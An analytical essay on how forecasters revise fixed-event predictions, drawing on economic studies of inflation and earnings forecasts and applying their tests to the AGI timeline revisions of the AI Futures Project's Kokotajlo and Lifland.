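A bank that forecasts inflation for 2027 every month from January to December makes twelve forecasts of one number. Economists call these fixed-event forecasts, and they show how quickly a forecaster responds to news. Nordhaus (1985) pointed out in the working paper *Forecasting Efficiency* that most studies had instead compared forecasts of different events, such as each January's forecast for the year ahead.

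The published version, Nordhaus (1987), tests this using only forecast revisions. A sound forecaster's current belief equals the average of their possible later beliefs, so one revision should not help anyone predict the next. If increases tend to follow increases, the forecaster is incorporating news into their forecasts slowly.

Suppose a forecaster has published 2.0% for next year's inflation and then reads news that warrants 3.0%. They dislike big changes, so each quarter they close only 40% of the remaining gap. If nothing else happens, the record looks like this:

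| Quarter | Published forecast | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40% | +0.40 |
| 2 | 2.64% | +0.24 |
| 3 | 2.78% | +0.14 |
| 4 | 2.87% | +0.09 |

Each revision is 60% of the one before. A reader who knows the habit can forecast 3.0% as soon as they see the first revision of +0.40. In a real record, new information arrives every quarter and obscures this pattern, but on average each revision is still 60% of the last one.

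Nordhaus ran 51 such tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and revisions were positively correlated in 50 of them. The tests were not independent, since forecasters were reacting to the same events, but chance is still a poor explanation. Lewis's defence of steady trends does not explain the result either, because Nordhaus's test takes account of the size of revisions. The Macron forecaster, whose rarer falls were larger, would pass it.

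The test can also help separate the two motives for an unchanged forecast. Forecasters who are saving effort should pass, because each revision reflects all the news so far, while those who want to look consistent should fail. Baley and Turén studied about 100 forecasters a year in Bloomberg's survey from 2010 to 2019. The correlation between one month's revision and the next was −0.04, or −0.11 excluding months without a change. These forecasters behaved more like people saving effort than people trying to look consistent. The slight negative correlation could come from noise, since a forecaster who accidentally goes a tenth of a point too high will probably correct it the next time.

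The average forecast can fail the test even when every individual forecaster passes. If half the panel responds fully to some news this quarter and the other half responds fully next quarter, the average moves in the same direction twice, even though each forecaster made the full revision at once.

### Averages that lag, individuals who overshoot

The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko (2015) used a related test, which asks whether a revision predicts the error that remains after it. In the example above, the first revision of 0.40 leaves 0.60 still to go, so each point of revision predicts 1.5 points of error. For a forecaster who closes a share G of the gap each time, that coefficient is

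$$\frac{1-G}{G}.$$

A positive coefficient means forecasts moved too little, and a negative one means they moved too far. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a coefficient of 1.2 for the average forecast of American inflation, which corresponds to closing about 45% of the gap each quarter. Across 13 economic variables, the coefficient averaged about 0.7, which corresponds to closing about 59% of the gap.

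They put this down to information that reaches forecasters slowly or imperfectly, and assumed that each forecaster handled their own information well. In that case an individual's revision should not predict that individual's error. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, checked this with 22 series of forecasts from two panels of about 40 forecasters each. The average forecast moved too little in 17 of the 22 series, while individuals typically moved too far in 14. About half of the results in each group were clear of chance at the usual standard. These four come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters:

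| Forecast | Coefficient for the average | Coefficient for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in nominal GDP | +0.56 | −0.22 |
| Industrial production | +0.71 | −0.16 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Unemployment | +0.82 | +0.34 |

When a forecaster raised their GDP growth forecast by one point, growth came in about 0.22 points below the new forecast on average. When the panel's average forecast rose by one point, growth came in about 0.56 points above the new average.

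Individual forecasters can over-react while their average under-reacts, because they know different things. Suppose three of them start at 2.0%, and each learns a separate fact that justifies a rise of 0.2 points. All three publish 2.3%. Somebody who knew all three facts would forecast 2.6%, so the average is 0.3 points too low. Each forecaster has still over-reacted to the fact they had, because the other two facts could as easily have pointed down. Over many such quarters, the outcome would average 2.2% when a forecaster publishes 2.3%.

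If all three had read the same fact, the average would have overshot too. Bordalo and colleagues prove that the average forecast lags less as more of the information becomes public, and they think this explains why it hardly lags for long-term interest rates, where everyone can see market prices. AI forecasters share most of their evidence, so their average is less likely to hide individual over-reaction than the average of economists who have their own industry contacts.

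Bordalo and colleagues trace the over-reaction to memory. News brings to mind the outcomes it has made more likely, and people then give those outcomes too much weight. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters respond roughly 50% more strongly to news than they should.

They also considered whether reputation could explain the results. Forecasters who wanted to smooth their forecasts or stay near the consensus would revise too little, but the study found that individuals revise too much. Competing for attention would make them revise too much. But forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters are anonymous, while those in the other panel, Blue Chip, are named, and the two groups over-react about equally. For the ten-year Treasury rate, the coefficients are −0.19 and −0.18. This suggests that naming forecasters has little effect on their revisions. The comparison is imperfect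 because the panels had different members, and an institution may well send the anonymous survey the same forecast it has already given its clients.

Baley and Turén have a rival explanation. In their model, beliefs follow the evidence perfectly, but published forecasts still show the same apparent over-reaction as real ones, because forecasters are penalized for each revision and want to stay close to the consensus. Published forecasts may therefore differ from what forecasters believe. But this explanation probably accounts for less in a quarterly survey than in a monthly one, since only about 2% of the GDP forecasts that Bordalo and colleagues studied stayed the same from one quarter to the next.

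These forecasts mostly cover the coming year. Long-run inflation forecasts have a horizon closer to that of an AGI forecast. Central Banking's *Professional long-run inflation forecasts are flawed* reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago found over-reaction to news in these too, along with persistent errors that outsiders could have predicted.

### Numbers that stay put when the survey arrives

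Forecasters in a scheduled survey have to answer each time, but they can repeat their last answer. Andrade and Le Bihan (2013), in *Inattentive professional forecasters*, found that members of the European Central Bank's quarterly panel often failed to update when new information came out, and that those who did update still disagreed with each other. An earlier version, Le Bihan and Andrade (2010), estimated that about 20% of forecasters ignored the new information each quarter.

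The rate looks much higher in monthly data. According to the Barcelona School of Economics, 58% of the monthly forecasts in Baley and Turén's sample were the same as the month before. The two figures are compatible, because a forecaster with a 58% chance of leaving a forecast unchanged each month has about a 20% chance of leaving it unchanged for three months. More frequent check-ins will therefore make the same person look more stubborn. Baley and Turén also left out anyone who never revised during a year, so the true monthly share of unchanged forecasts is somewhat higher.

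The longer a forecast had stood in the data, the less likely it was to change. Forecasters revised about half of new forecasts in the following month, but less than 30% of those that had stood for six months. People may grow attached to old forecasts. It may also be that diligent forecasters have already revised theirs, so most of the six-month-old forecasts belong to people who seldom revise.

The calendar itself seems to affect when forecasters revise. *Why are inflation forecasts sticky?* examined panels of professional forecasters in France and Germany and found them especially likely to update three or six months after their last update. This held even after the analysis accounted for institutions that officially produce forecasts every quarter or half-year. The finding suggests that many forecasters review the evidence at intervals rather than watching it continuously for a reason to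 revise.

Inattention alone cannot explain the European data. Andrade and Le Bihan tried to reproduce the data with a model in which some forecasters miss the news altogether and others see it imprecisely. The model failed mainly because real forecasters changed their forecasts very slowly but disagreed less than it predicted. People who miss different news at different times should disagree more. A shared reference point, or attention to one another's forecasts, would help explain the agreement.

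When the ECB (2024) asked 41 institutions on the panel how they made their forecasts, some said that they produced longer-term ones only for the ECB's survey. On average, about 30% of short-term forecasts rested mainly on judgement, compared with about 60% of those for four to five years ahead. For inflation five years ahead, the institutions most often mentioned using the ECB's own inflation target, and their use of other people's survey forecasts had grown the most since earlier surveys. About two-thirds said that they regularly checked how accurate their forecasts had been.

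So forecasters asked for a number on a schedule can give one without much thought. An AI forecaster who has promised quarterly updates but has no new analysis can likewise repeat last quarter's number or go along with what everyone else says.

But leaving a forecast unchanged is sometimes right. In the second quarter of 2026, the panel raised its inflation forecast for 2026 markedly and its forecast for 2027 by less, and left its longer-term forecast unchanged (ECB, 2026). Panel members had earlier said that an oil-price shock's effect on inflation mostly fades after about two years. Forecasters who believe that should revise their near-term forecasts and keep their longer-term ones.

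### Careers and bold forecasts

Stock analysts work for brokerage houses, which can see their forecasts and fire them. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. With accuracy held equal, they were also more likely to lose their jobs for forecasts far from the consensus. Inexperienced analysts therefore have good reason to stay near the consensus, as models of reputational herding predict.

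Hong and colleagues reported in their 1998 version that older analysts strayed further from the consensus than younger ones, published earlier and revised less often. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, a better record or a larger employer, and less likely if they covered many industries.

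This fits only half of Prendergast and Stole's model, in which newcomers exaggerate and experienced people stick to their earlier positions. The experienced analysts did revise less often, but the new ones were timid. One reason may be that newcomers in the model only need to look clever, while new analysts also need to avoid being fired.

Experience might make people bolder for a more innocent reason, since skilled forecasters tend to hold more extreme views honestly. That makes it harder to explain why Owen Lamont (2002) found that economists who forecast the American economy for a business magazine made more extreme but less accurate forecasts as they became older and better established. Houck, who set out to re-examine Lamont's idea with a newspaper's forecasters in *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel*, summarises it more cautiously, writing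 that deviations from the consensus grew with time in many instances.

If the older economists had simply known more, their forecasts should have improved. Lamont took his result as evidence that concern for reputation influenced their forecasts. An established forecaster can survive a bad miss, and an unusual forecast that comes true brings a lot of publicity. However, growing overconfidence would produce much the same data.

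Employers reward optimism as well as accuracy. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than the consensus were also more likely to make such a move. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had helped to issue, their careers depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same shift occurred across the market during the stock-market boom of the late 1990s.

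### Copying, or reading the same news

Forecasters who agree may be copying each other, or they may have honestly reached the same view from the same evidence. Economists call this an identification problem because both explanations fit the same data. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, collected forecasts of profits at about 2,800 companies in America, Europe and Japan between 1987 and 2004. The typical error was three to ten times as large as the typical disagreement between analysts. They took this as strong evidence of herding, but analysts who honestly relied on the same evidence could have produced the same pattern.

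Guedj and Bouchaud considered the objection that analysts simply share information. They answered that information which leads to such large errors must have been ambiguous, and that independent analysts would have read it in different ways. But evidence can be clear and still leave out what matters. Suppose ten analysts read the same company statement and honestly forecast a profit of about $2.00 a share, give or take five cents. A factory then burns down, and the profit is $1.50. The error is ten times the disagreement, even though no analyst copied another. Guedj and Bouchaud's data contain signs of such surprises, since analysts' errors on companies in the same industry tended to go together, as they would if events had surprised everyone at once.

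Baley and Turén face the same difficulty. Bloomberg's users can see the consensus at any time, and forecasters far from it were more likely to revise and usually moved towards it. They acknowledge that this may reflect shared information as well as pressure not to stand out. They propose statistically removing the consensus from each revision to get a cleaner measure of private beliefs, but this also removes legitimate shared news.

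Other studies avoid this problem by looking at something besides agreement. Shared information can explain why analysts agree, but not why brokerage houses fire inexperienced analysts who disagree, as Hong and colleagues found, or why the forecasts of Lamont's economists moved apart as they aged. Hong and colleagues' method has its own gap, since an employer may know of weaknesses that a record of accuracy doesn't capture.

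Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann (1996) tested whether concern for reputation affects how forecasters revise. Clients can see a forecaster's revisions before anyone knows the outcome, so if good forecasters tend to revise in a certain way, weaker ones have a reason to imitate them. If the most accurate forecasters make small revisions, for example, imitators should revise by less than their evidence warrants. Forecasts should then err towards the habits of good forecasters, but the interest-rate forecasts in this study erred towards the habits of the least accurate ones. Ehrbeck and Waldmann rejected their reputational models and thought that ordinary mistakes in judgement explained the data better.

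The most direct solution came from Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati (2006), in *Who Herds?*. They took every analyst's forecast that was above the consensus at the time and counted how often the company's profit came in below the forecast. An honest forecaster should overshoot like this about half the time, however much information they share with others. The rate should be lower for forecasters who shade towards the consensus and higher for those who exaggerate their difference from it.

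They did the same for forecasts below the consensus and averaged the two rates. Averaging corrects for surprises that affect everyone. If a boom lifts all profits, forecasts above the consensus may be too high only 30% of the time, but those below it will be too low 70% of the time, so the average is still 50%. On this test, analysts exaggerated their differences from the consensus rather than herding toward it.

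One study of similar data reached a different conclusion, classing about 75% of analysts as herding and about 10% as doing the opposite (cited in Gualdi and De Martino, 2009, *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*). But a test that allows for shared information deserves more weight here, and its result agrees with the finding that individual economists overreact to their own news.

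Exaggeration can also coexist with the penalties that young analysts face. Hong and colleagues compared inexperienced analysts with experienced ones, while Bernhardt and colleagues compared analysts' forecasts with honest ones. Young analysts could therefore be more cautious than experienced ones and still exaggerate. Some of the exaggeration may also come from sincere overconfidence, since Bernhardt's test detects distorted forecasts without identifying the reason.

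### How far this applies to AI forecasts

Public AI forecasters also revise under their own names, can see one another's forecasts, and draw on largely the same evidence. Similar AGI dates are therefore no better proof of herding than similar profit forecasts.

The biggest difference is how soon the outcome is known. The inflation figure for a given year is published shortly after the year ends, and most of the forecasts here were for outcomes no more than a year or two away. Error tests such as Coibion and Gorodnichenko's or Bernhardt's need hundreds of outcomes, and the arrival of AGI is only one. The tests could be run on AI forecasts that resolve quickly, such as those of benchmark scores or company revenues.

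Nordhaus's test can be applied to AGI forecasts because it needs no outcome, but it has two problems there. The first is a shortage of data. Even for inflation, each event gives only a few revisions, so Clements pooled them across events in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997). Someone who updates an AGI forecast every quarter for five years produces only 18 pairs of consecutive revisions, so a correlation below about 0.47 would not be statistically significant at the 5% level. Pooling several forecasters helps less than their number suggests, because they react to the same news.

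The other problem is that everyone's record so far comes from a world without AGI. Until AGI arrives, the forecaster with a constant 10% chance each year lowers their probability for 2030 at every revision, so they would fail Nordhaus's test even though they updated perfectly. Inflation forecasts don't have this problem, because forecasters can keep revising their forecast for a given year until that year ends, whatever inflation turns out to be. A run of revisions towards earlier AGI dates is therefore better evidence of slow updating than a run towards later ones.

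Analysts and AI forecasters also face different career pressures. A brokerage house can compare an analyst's forecasts with reported profits every year and fire the analyst for inaccuracy. Nobody can do that with an AGI date, so an employer or funder has to judge by reputation, or by whether the forecast suits them. Analysts' pay depends on clients, and Hong and Kubik's findings show that an employer's business with the company being forecast can affect how it judges its analysts. AI forecasters may depend on donors who worry about AI, on investors in it or on the companies that build it, and each of these may prefer certain dates. Analysts could at least build a record of accuracy to set against such pressure, though that record counted for less during a boom, when investors most needed it.

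## Revised AGI timelines by named forecasters

Some AI forecasters can show how their AGI dates have changed, though none yet has a record of accurate ones. The AI Futures Project has the most detailed record of changes. In January 2026 it went through its members' old posts, comments and survey answers and listed Kokotajlo's median for AGI since 2018 and Lifland's since 2021, with whatever reasons it could recover. It extended both lists in its April, August and November 2026 updates.

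### Kokotajlo's medians and Lifland's

| Date of Kokotajlo's forecast | Median for AGI | Reason given, or what the number measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | The project's inference from a 30% chance of human-machine parity by 2040 |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | The same inference from a 40% chance |
| November 2020 | 2030 | A 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | None listed |
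| December 2022 | 2027 | He had joined OpenAI |
| February 2025 | 2028 | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, and smaller gains from scaling up training |
| August 2025 | end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | about 2030 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027* |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | First forecast after the team released a new model |
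| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | Faster progress by coding agents |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | New forecasting methods, and a new assumption of the fastest feasible development |

| Date of Lifland's forecast | Median for AGI | Reason given, or what the number measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI, a different milestone |
| July 2022 | 2050 | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
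| January 2024 | 2038 | Probably faster progress than he expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | Partly time spent around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | 2032 | Early results from the team's model, and high scores on a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | The finished model |
| July 2025 | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
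| November 2025 | 2035 | Early results from the next model |
| April 2026 | about mid-2033 | Faster progress by coding agents |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | The same changes as for Kokotajlo |

Both moved earlier again in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI arriving before 2028 at 35–65%. All of them expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. A company reaches that milestone roughly when it would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones.

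The early entries are less certain than they look. In 2018 Kokotajlo answered a Metaculus question by giving a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. The project converted these answers into medians of 2070 and 2050, with a "maybe" each time. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, the medians would be about 2061 and 2047. The ten-point increase in probability therefore became a revision of twenty or fourteen years, depending on the conversion.

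Several entries also refer to different events. Kokotajlo's 2030 was his date for the point after which people could no longer change the outcome, which may not coincide with AGI. One of his 2027 entries, from November 2023, was for when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. The steepest shifts in both records therefore partly reflect changes in the event being forecast, as well as changes of mind.

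The August 2026 update made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, which can also move a date by itself. Earlier materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, though the members hadn't thought much about this and some were assuming full speed. Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance by 2030 at full speed, and sees a 20% chance of a slowdown that would rule out AGI by then. Their unconditional forecast is 40%, but under the new condition they would report 50% without having learned anything. This may explain some of August's small move towards earlier dates, but members who already assumed full speed had nothing to adjust.

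### Revisions in both directions

Forecasters who update honestly should sometimes move their timelines later as well as earlier, and be able to name the evidence. Kokotajlo moved his median later by about three and a half years between January 2025 and January 2026, while his best-known work still had 2027 in its title. Lifland moved his later by four years between April and November 2025. Both then moved their medians earlier again.

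Outside criticism contributed to one of these changes. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that Peter Johnson, a reader of the original timelines model, had pointed out problems in it, and that a pseudonymous critic called titotal later published a long critique. Lifland accepted some of titotal's objections but rejected the argument that such modelling has little value. The team corrected the model, and his median moved from 2031 to 2033 partly as a result. Johnson and titotal could make these criticisms because the team had published its reasoning as well as a date.

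The April 2026 revision has the most specific reasons of any in the record. The team relies on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks at which an AI succeeds half the time. According to the AI Futures Project, three newly tested AI models continued a fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

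Part of Kokotajlo's revision did not come from measurements. He also lowered the horizon he thought such an AI would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This requirement uses a stricter horizon, for tasks the AI completes 80% of the time. With the horizon doubling every four months, the lower requirement brings the milestone about six months closer, which is roughly a third of his revision. Readers can't check his impression of the model the way they can check the doubling time.

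The order of the revisions is less reassuring, because each forecaster changed direction only twice. Counting November 2026, Kokotajlo made eleven revisions: four to earlier dates, four to later dates, then three to earlier dates. Lifland made ten: five earlier, two later, then three earlier. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, eleven revisions would have two or fewer reversals about one time in eighteen, and ten would about one time in eleven. On Nordhaus's test, such runs are a sign of slow updating, and the runs towards earlier dates are stronger evidence of it.

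The evidence for slow updating is still weak. A sound forecast can move in the same direction over several revisions, and some of these revisions are tiny. The two men also used the same model and read the same results, so their records together provide little more evidence than one would alone.

Probabilities for a fixed date avoid some of these difficulties. In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median was 2027, so he gave AGI roughly an even chance by the end of that year. Early in 2026 Lifland put Kokotajlo's figure for the same date at about 20%, and that November the team's range was 35–65%. The two changes add up to a squared movement of between 0.11 and 0.29. His uncertainty about the question has hardly fallen, so his movement is larger than Augenblick and Rabin's test would predict on average. But a sound forecaster who starts at 50% should average a total of 0.25, and only a total above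 about 2 would be strong evidence of unsound updating, so Kokotajlo's changes are well within what honest updating allows.

The project gives the fewest reasons for some of the largest revisions. It gives none for Kokotajlo's move from 2050 to 2030 during 2020, and Lifland writes that he forgets exactly why he moved from 2050 to 2038. According to the December 2022 entry, Kokotajlo joined OpenAI late that year and his median fell to 2027, but according to a quotation just above it, he joined early in 2022 with a median of 2029. If the quotation is right, his median did not change for most of his first year at the company. Dated entries written at the time would have shown when he joined and when his median changed.

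### More than two years at 2027

Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 until February 2025, the longest unchanged stretch in either record and the obvious place to look for anchoring.

But Kokotajlo's view may have changed even though his median stayed at the middle of 2027. In December 2022 that was about four and a half years away, which implies a 14% chance of AGI each year if the chance is the same every year. By January 2025 it was less than two and a half years away, which implies 25% a year. He must have become more confident that AGI was near, unless he had always expected it to arrive around a particular date. Greater confidence may have been sensible, since GPT-4 and the first AI models trained to reason at length came out in those two years. Without his full distribution for each date, readers can't tell whether he was responding to the news or repeating a number.

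There is better evidence that the scenario kept its date after the forecast behind it changed. Lifland says that *AI 2027* matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median was 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the scenario's authors, explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and "because it would be annoying to change". Lifland gave AXRP the same explanation in more detail, saying that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. This is the scoring model's cost of revising, which is far higher for a detailed scenario than for a single number.

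In January 2026, Lifland forecast AGI for January 2035, close to the figure he had given two months before. The new model's date was about a year and a half later, which puts it around mid-2036. He chose an earlier date because the model left out AI's effects on chip research and on the wider economy, both of which would bring AGI sooner, though this reason would also appeal to someone attached to 2035.

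The team acknowledged this risk in its August update, saying that members might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed their views. As a safeguard, they avoided looking at results while choosing inputs, except that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified model before setting some of his. For an earlier version, he had written down how much harder he thought it was for AI to progress from one task length to another, without knowing what date his answers would imply.

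One part of Lifland's forecast will hardly change, whatever the next benchmark shows. He expects time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that beats people at everything would have no limit on the length of task it could do. He gave this pattern a weight of 45% in the original model and 90% in the new one. He told AXRP that his belief depends little on past data, so he is unsure how much the data should determine the curve. The shape of that curve can move the final date by years. A critic could reasonably call this anchoring, though Lifland could reasonably answer that his argument is about where the trend must end, which a few years of measurements can't refute.

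### Colleagues and shared evidence

In January 2024, when the team began work on what became *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. When they published it in April 2025, after fifteen months of joint work, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so the gap between them had narrowed from eleven years to three.

Lifland and Kokotajlo influenced each other, and their timelines moved closer together. Social pressure could explain this, and so could joint work on the same model and data. Lifland mentions the company of people with shorter timelines, and in 2021 he had discounted such people's views because the field attracts them. Kokotajlo wrote in February 2025 that an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic had persuaded him to move his timeline later, and that he was probably open to it because gains from training had slowed. He was unusually frank about how a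 colleague's argument mixed with his own reading of the news.

The gap then widened, and by November 2025 the medians were 2030 and 2035. Two people who were simply copying each other would not have moved apart again while working in the same small team, so this counts against herding. In comments on the August 2026 update, a reader pointed out that the two forecasts had not drawn closer together. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning, and in another reply a team member wrote that it was causing them angst and that the team should discuss it more. A different reader preferred a group with varied views and no pressure to conform. Less than three months later, every author forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. METR's report was a major piece of shared evidence, so agreement was to be expected, but the team had also said that it wanted to resolve its differences.

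It is hard to tell whether Greenblatt's influence or his evidence led Kokotajlo to move his AGI timeline to the end of 2029. Kokotajlo announced the change in August 2025, the day after a conversation with Greenblatt. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) explains why Greenblatt had changed his own mind. He had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress, in which AI would already be doing eight-hour tasks. Instead, progress sped up without that jump, with the time horizon doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of Greenblatt's view but kept a somewhat different number, which suggests he was not simply copying him.

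In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its timelines slightly earlier partly because researchers it respects at AI companies still expected automated AI research soon, and were saying so in private as well as in public. It argued, reasonably, that if nobody at those companies thought AI could replace programmers by 2029, that would be a strong reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do must count slightly in favour. This evidence is limited because company researchers may have their own reasons to sound optimistic, and because the project chose whose opinions to respect.

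Kokotajlo also influences other forecasters. A participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* admitted that his timelines had depended heavily on whom he had talked to last. His median time to superintelligence was decades when he had last talked to certain sceptical colleagues, but under ten years when he had last talked to Kokotajlo. He added that *AI 2027* had strengthened his belief in short timelines. If the AI Futures Project counted his shorter timeline as independent support, it would partly be counting its own opinion again.

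### Quarterly updates and a graded scenario

The project has not kept strictly to its quarterly schedule. The update after April's came 136 days later, on 16 August 2026, and the next came 86 days after that, on 10 November. The project labelled them "Q2.5" and "Q3.5".

A schedule can leave a published forecast out of date after its author's view has changed. In the AXRP interview, recorded before the April update, Lifland gave his official medians and warned that his actual timelines were probably a bit shorter. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out since the last official forecast, and Anthropic had reported impressive revenue from its coding agent. He gave his AGI median as 2035, "but maybe 2034 soon". A forecaster who already expects to move earlier, because of news that has already arrived, should update at once. Lifland told listeners about the gap, but anyone reading only the website saw a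 number he no longer quite believed. An official update takes a team weeks of modelling, so a delay is understandable, but adding a one-line note beside the old number would take little effort.

Another kind of check-in is to grade a scenario's predictions against events. *AI 2027* makes many specific predictions about benchmarks, spending and company revenue. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's speed, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

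The estimate depends on how the graders average the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while the individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred the lower range, which was less favorable to their scenario. They estimated about 75% by July and 70–90% in August. Part of the rise came from new data, but the list of predictions had also changed. In August the team dropped the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and decided it could not grade the predicted computing budget of the leading Chinese company.

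Critics thought the headline figure of 65% hid the most important miss. One pointed out that, on the project's own estimates, the speed-up AI was giving to AI researchers had reached only 17% of the scenario's forecast, and that benchmarks and data centres accounted for most of the 65%. The team replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since passed the scenario's forecast. In August it also explained that the 17% was low partly because the scenario had started from too high an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research, which the team had since lowered.

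The grading influenced the forecasts. If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's speed, AI would replace programmers in 2028, and the April update cited this in support of its new dates. In August, Kokotajlo moved his coding forecast one month earlier to account for the 75% figure. A forecaster who has to compare old predictions with events, and then explain what the comparison implies for the current forecast, can less easily ignore the results.

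This grade is not a proper scoring rule, because the predictions describe one story and carry no probabilities. It can show that events are running behind the story, but not whether the forecasters were right to give AGI a 50% chance by 2028. The forecasters also choose the predictions, data and weights themselves, a freedom they would lose if somebody else graded a fixed list. The AI Futures Project has taken a small step in that direction with a January 2026 post, listed in its archive as "Forecast how AI will progress in 2026", which invites readers to predict benchmark scores, revenues and public opinion for the end of the year. Anyone can check those predictions within months.

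### Headlines about a changed date

In January 2026, newspapers including the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* confused the old mode with a new model's output. The *Guardian* ran a headline about a leading expert delaying the "possible destruction of humanity". Some articles also implied that the team had been confident about 2027, though it had said from the start that it was not.

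In its correction, the AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame for not giving its old medians or its new mode much prominence. It made Kokotajlo's forecast the default on its website because journalists kept attributing Lifland's to him. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030. His most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029, according to Lifland.

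In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still reported that Kokotajlo had revised his median from 2027 to 2034, although that claim had already been corrected. Both years were wrong, and by then he had moved his forecast earlier twice. Forecasters who revise cannot count on readers seeing their latest number or the reasons for it.

The title made this worse. Lifland said on AXRP that it had led people to focus on the date more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median. He also thought it had pushed many people in the right direction, towards believing AGI could come soon. The year has been described in three ways that can all be true. It was Kokotajlo's median when drafting began and his most likely year at publication, and Astral Codex Ten suggested that readers treat it as a fast scenario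 at about the 80th percentile.

A forecaster who fears such headlines has a reason to leave old dates alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland still moved their dates later several times in 2025, which is the best evidence in the record that concern for their reputations did not control their forecasts. They do seem aware of how revisions look, since the subtitle of the April 2026 update reads "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

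### 2027 after all

The November 2026 update raises the opposite suspicion. According to its title, the intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027 "after all", which would vindicate the work that made the team famous. The post also calls for an urgent pause in frontier AI development, and a near date strengthens that case. The team therefore has two reasons to like the forecast, though neither shows that it is wrong.

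Their argument starts with METR's review of Anthropic. *前OpenAI研究员改口* ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune"), a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026), describes the review. METR spent eleven weeks reading internal data and interviewing staff. It combined many benchmark results into one index and estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about test difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, stressing its uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

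The project's central figure comes from those two numbers. The extra speed is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. The same calculation gives under 1.1 with METR's lowest estimate and about 2.5 with its highest. The team calculates that the *AI 2027* scenario would not have reached 1.7 until around April 2027, so reality was about five months ahead of it.

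Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. The project's model, restricted to runs that matched METR's figures, gave February 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic had automated gave late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Nearly all the methods use figures from inside one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also tried to work out why their earlier model had missed the acceleration, but reached no strong conclusion.

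Readers can check only part of this. Anthropic removed confidential material from the public report, arguing that it could help other developers speed up their own research. METR said the removed material included most of the evidence it found most useful for judging its main conclusions. The published curves support the figure of 1.9, but the 80% rests largely on METR's judgement of documents that outsiders can't see. To that extent the revision depends on deferring to METR. Deferring to a careful evaluator with access to private data may well be honest updating, but if forecasters all defer to the same evaluator, they will all repeat its errors.

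Tadepalli argued that the 80% is too high. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. He calculated that if the latter had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone would make progress about 1.24 times as fast. He thinks it probably did grow faster, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experiments to run.

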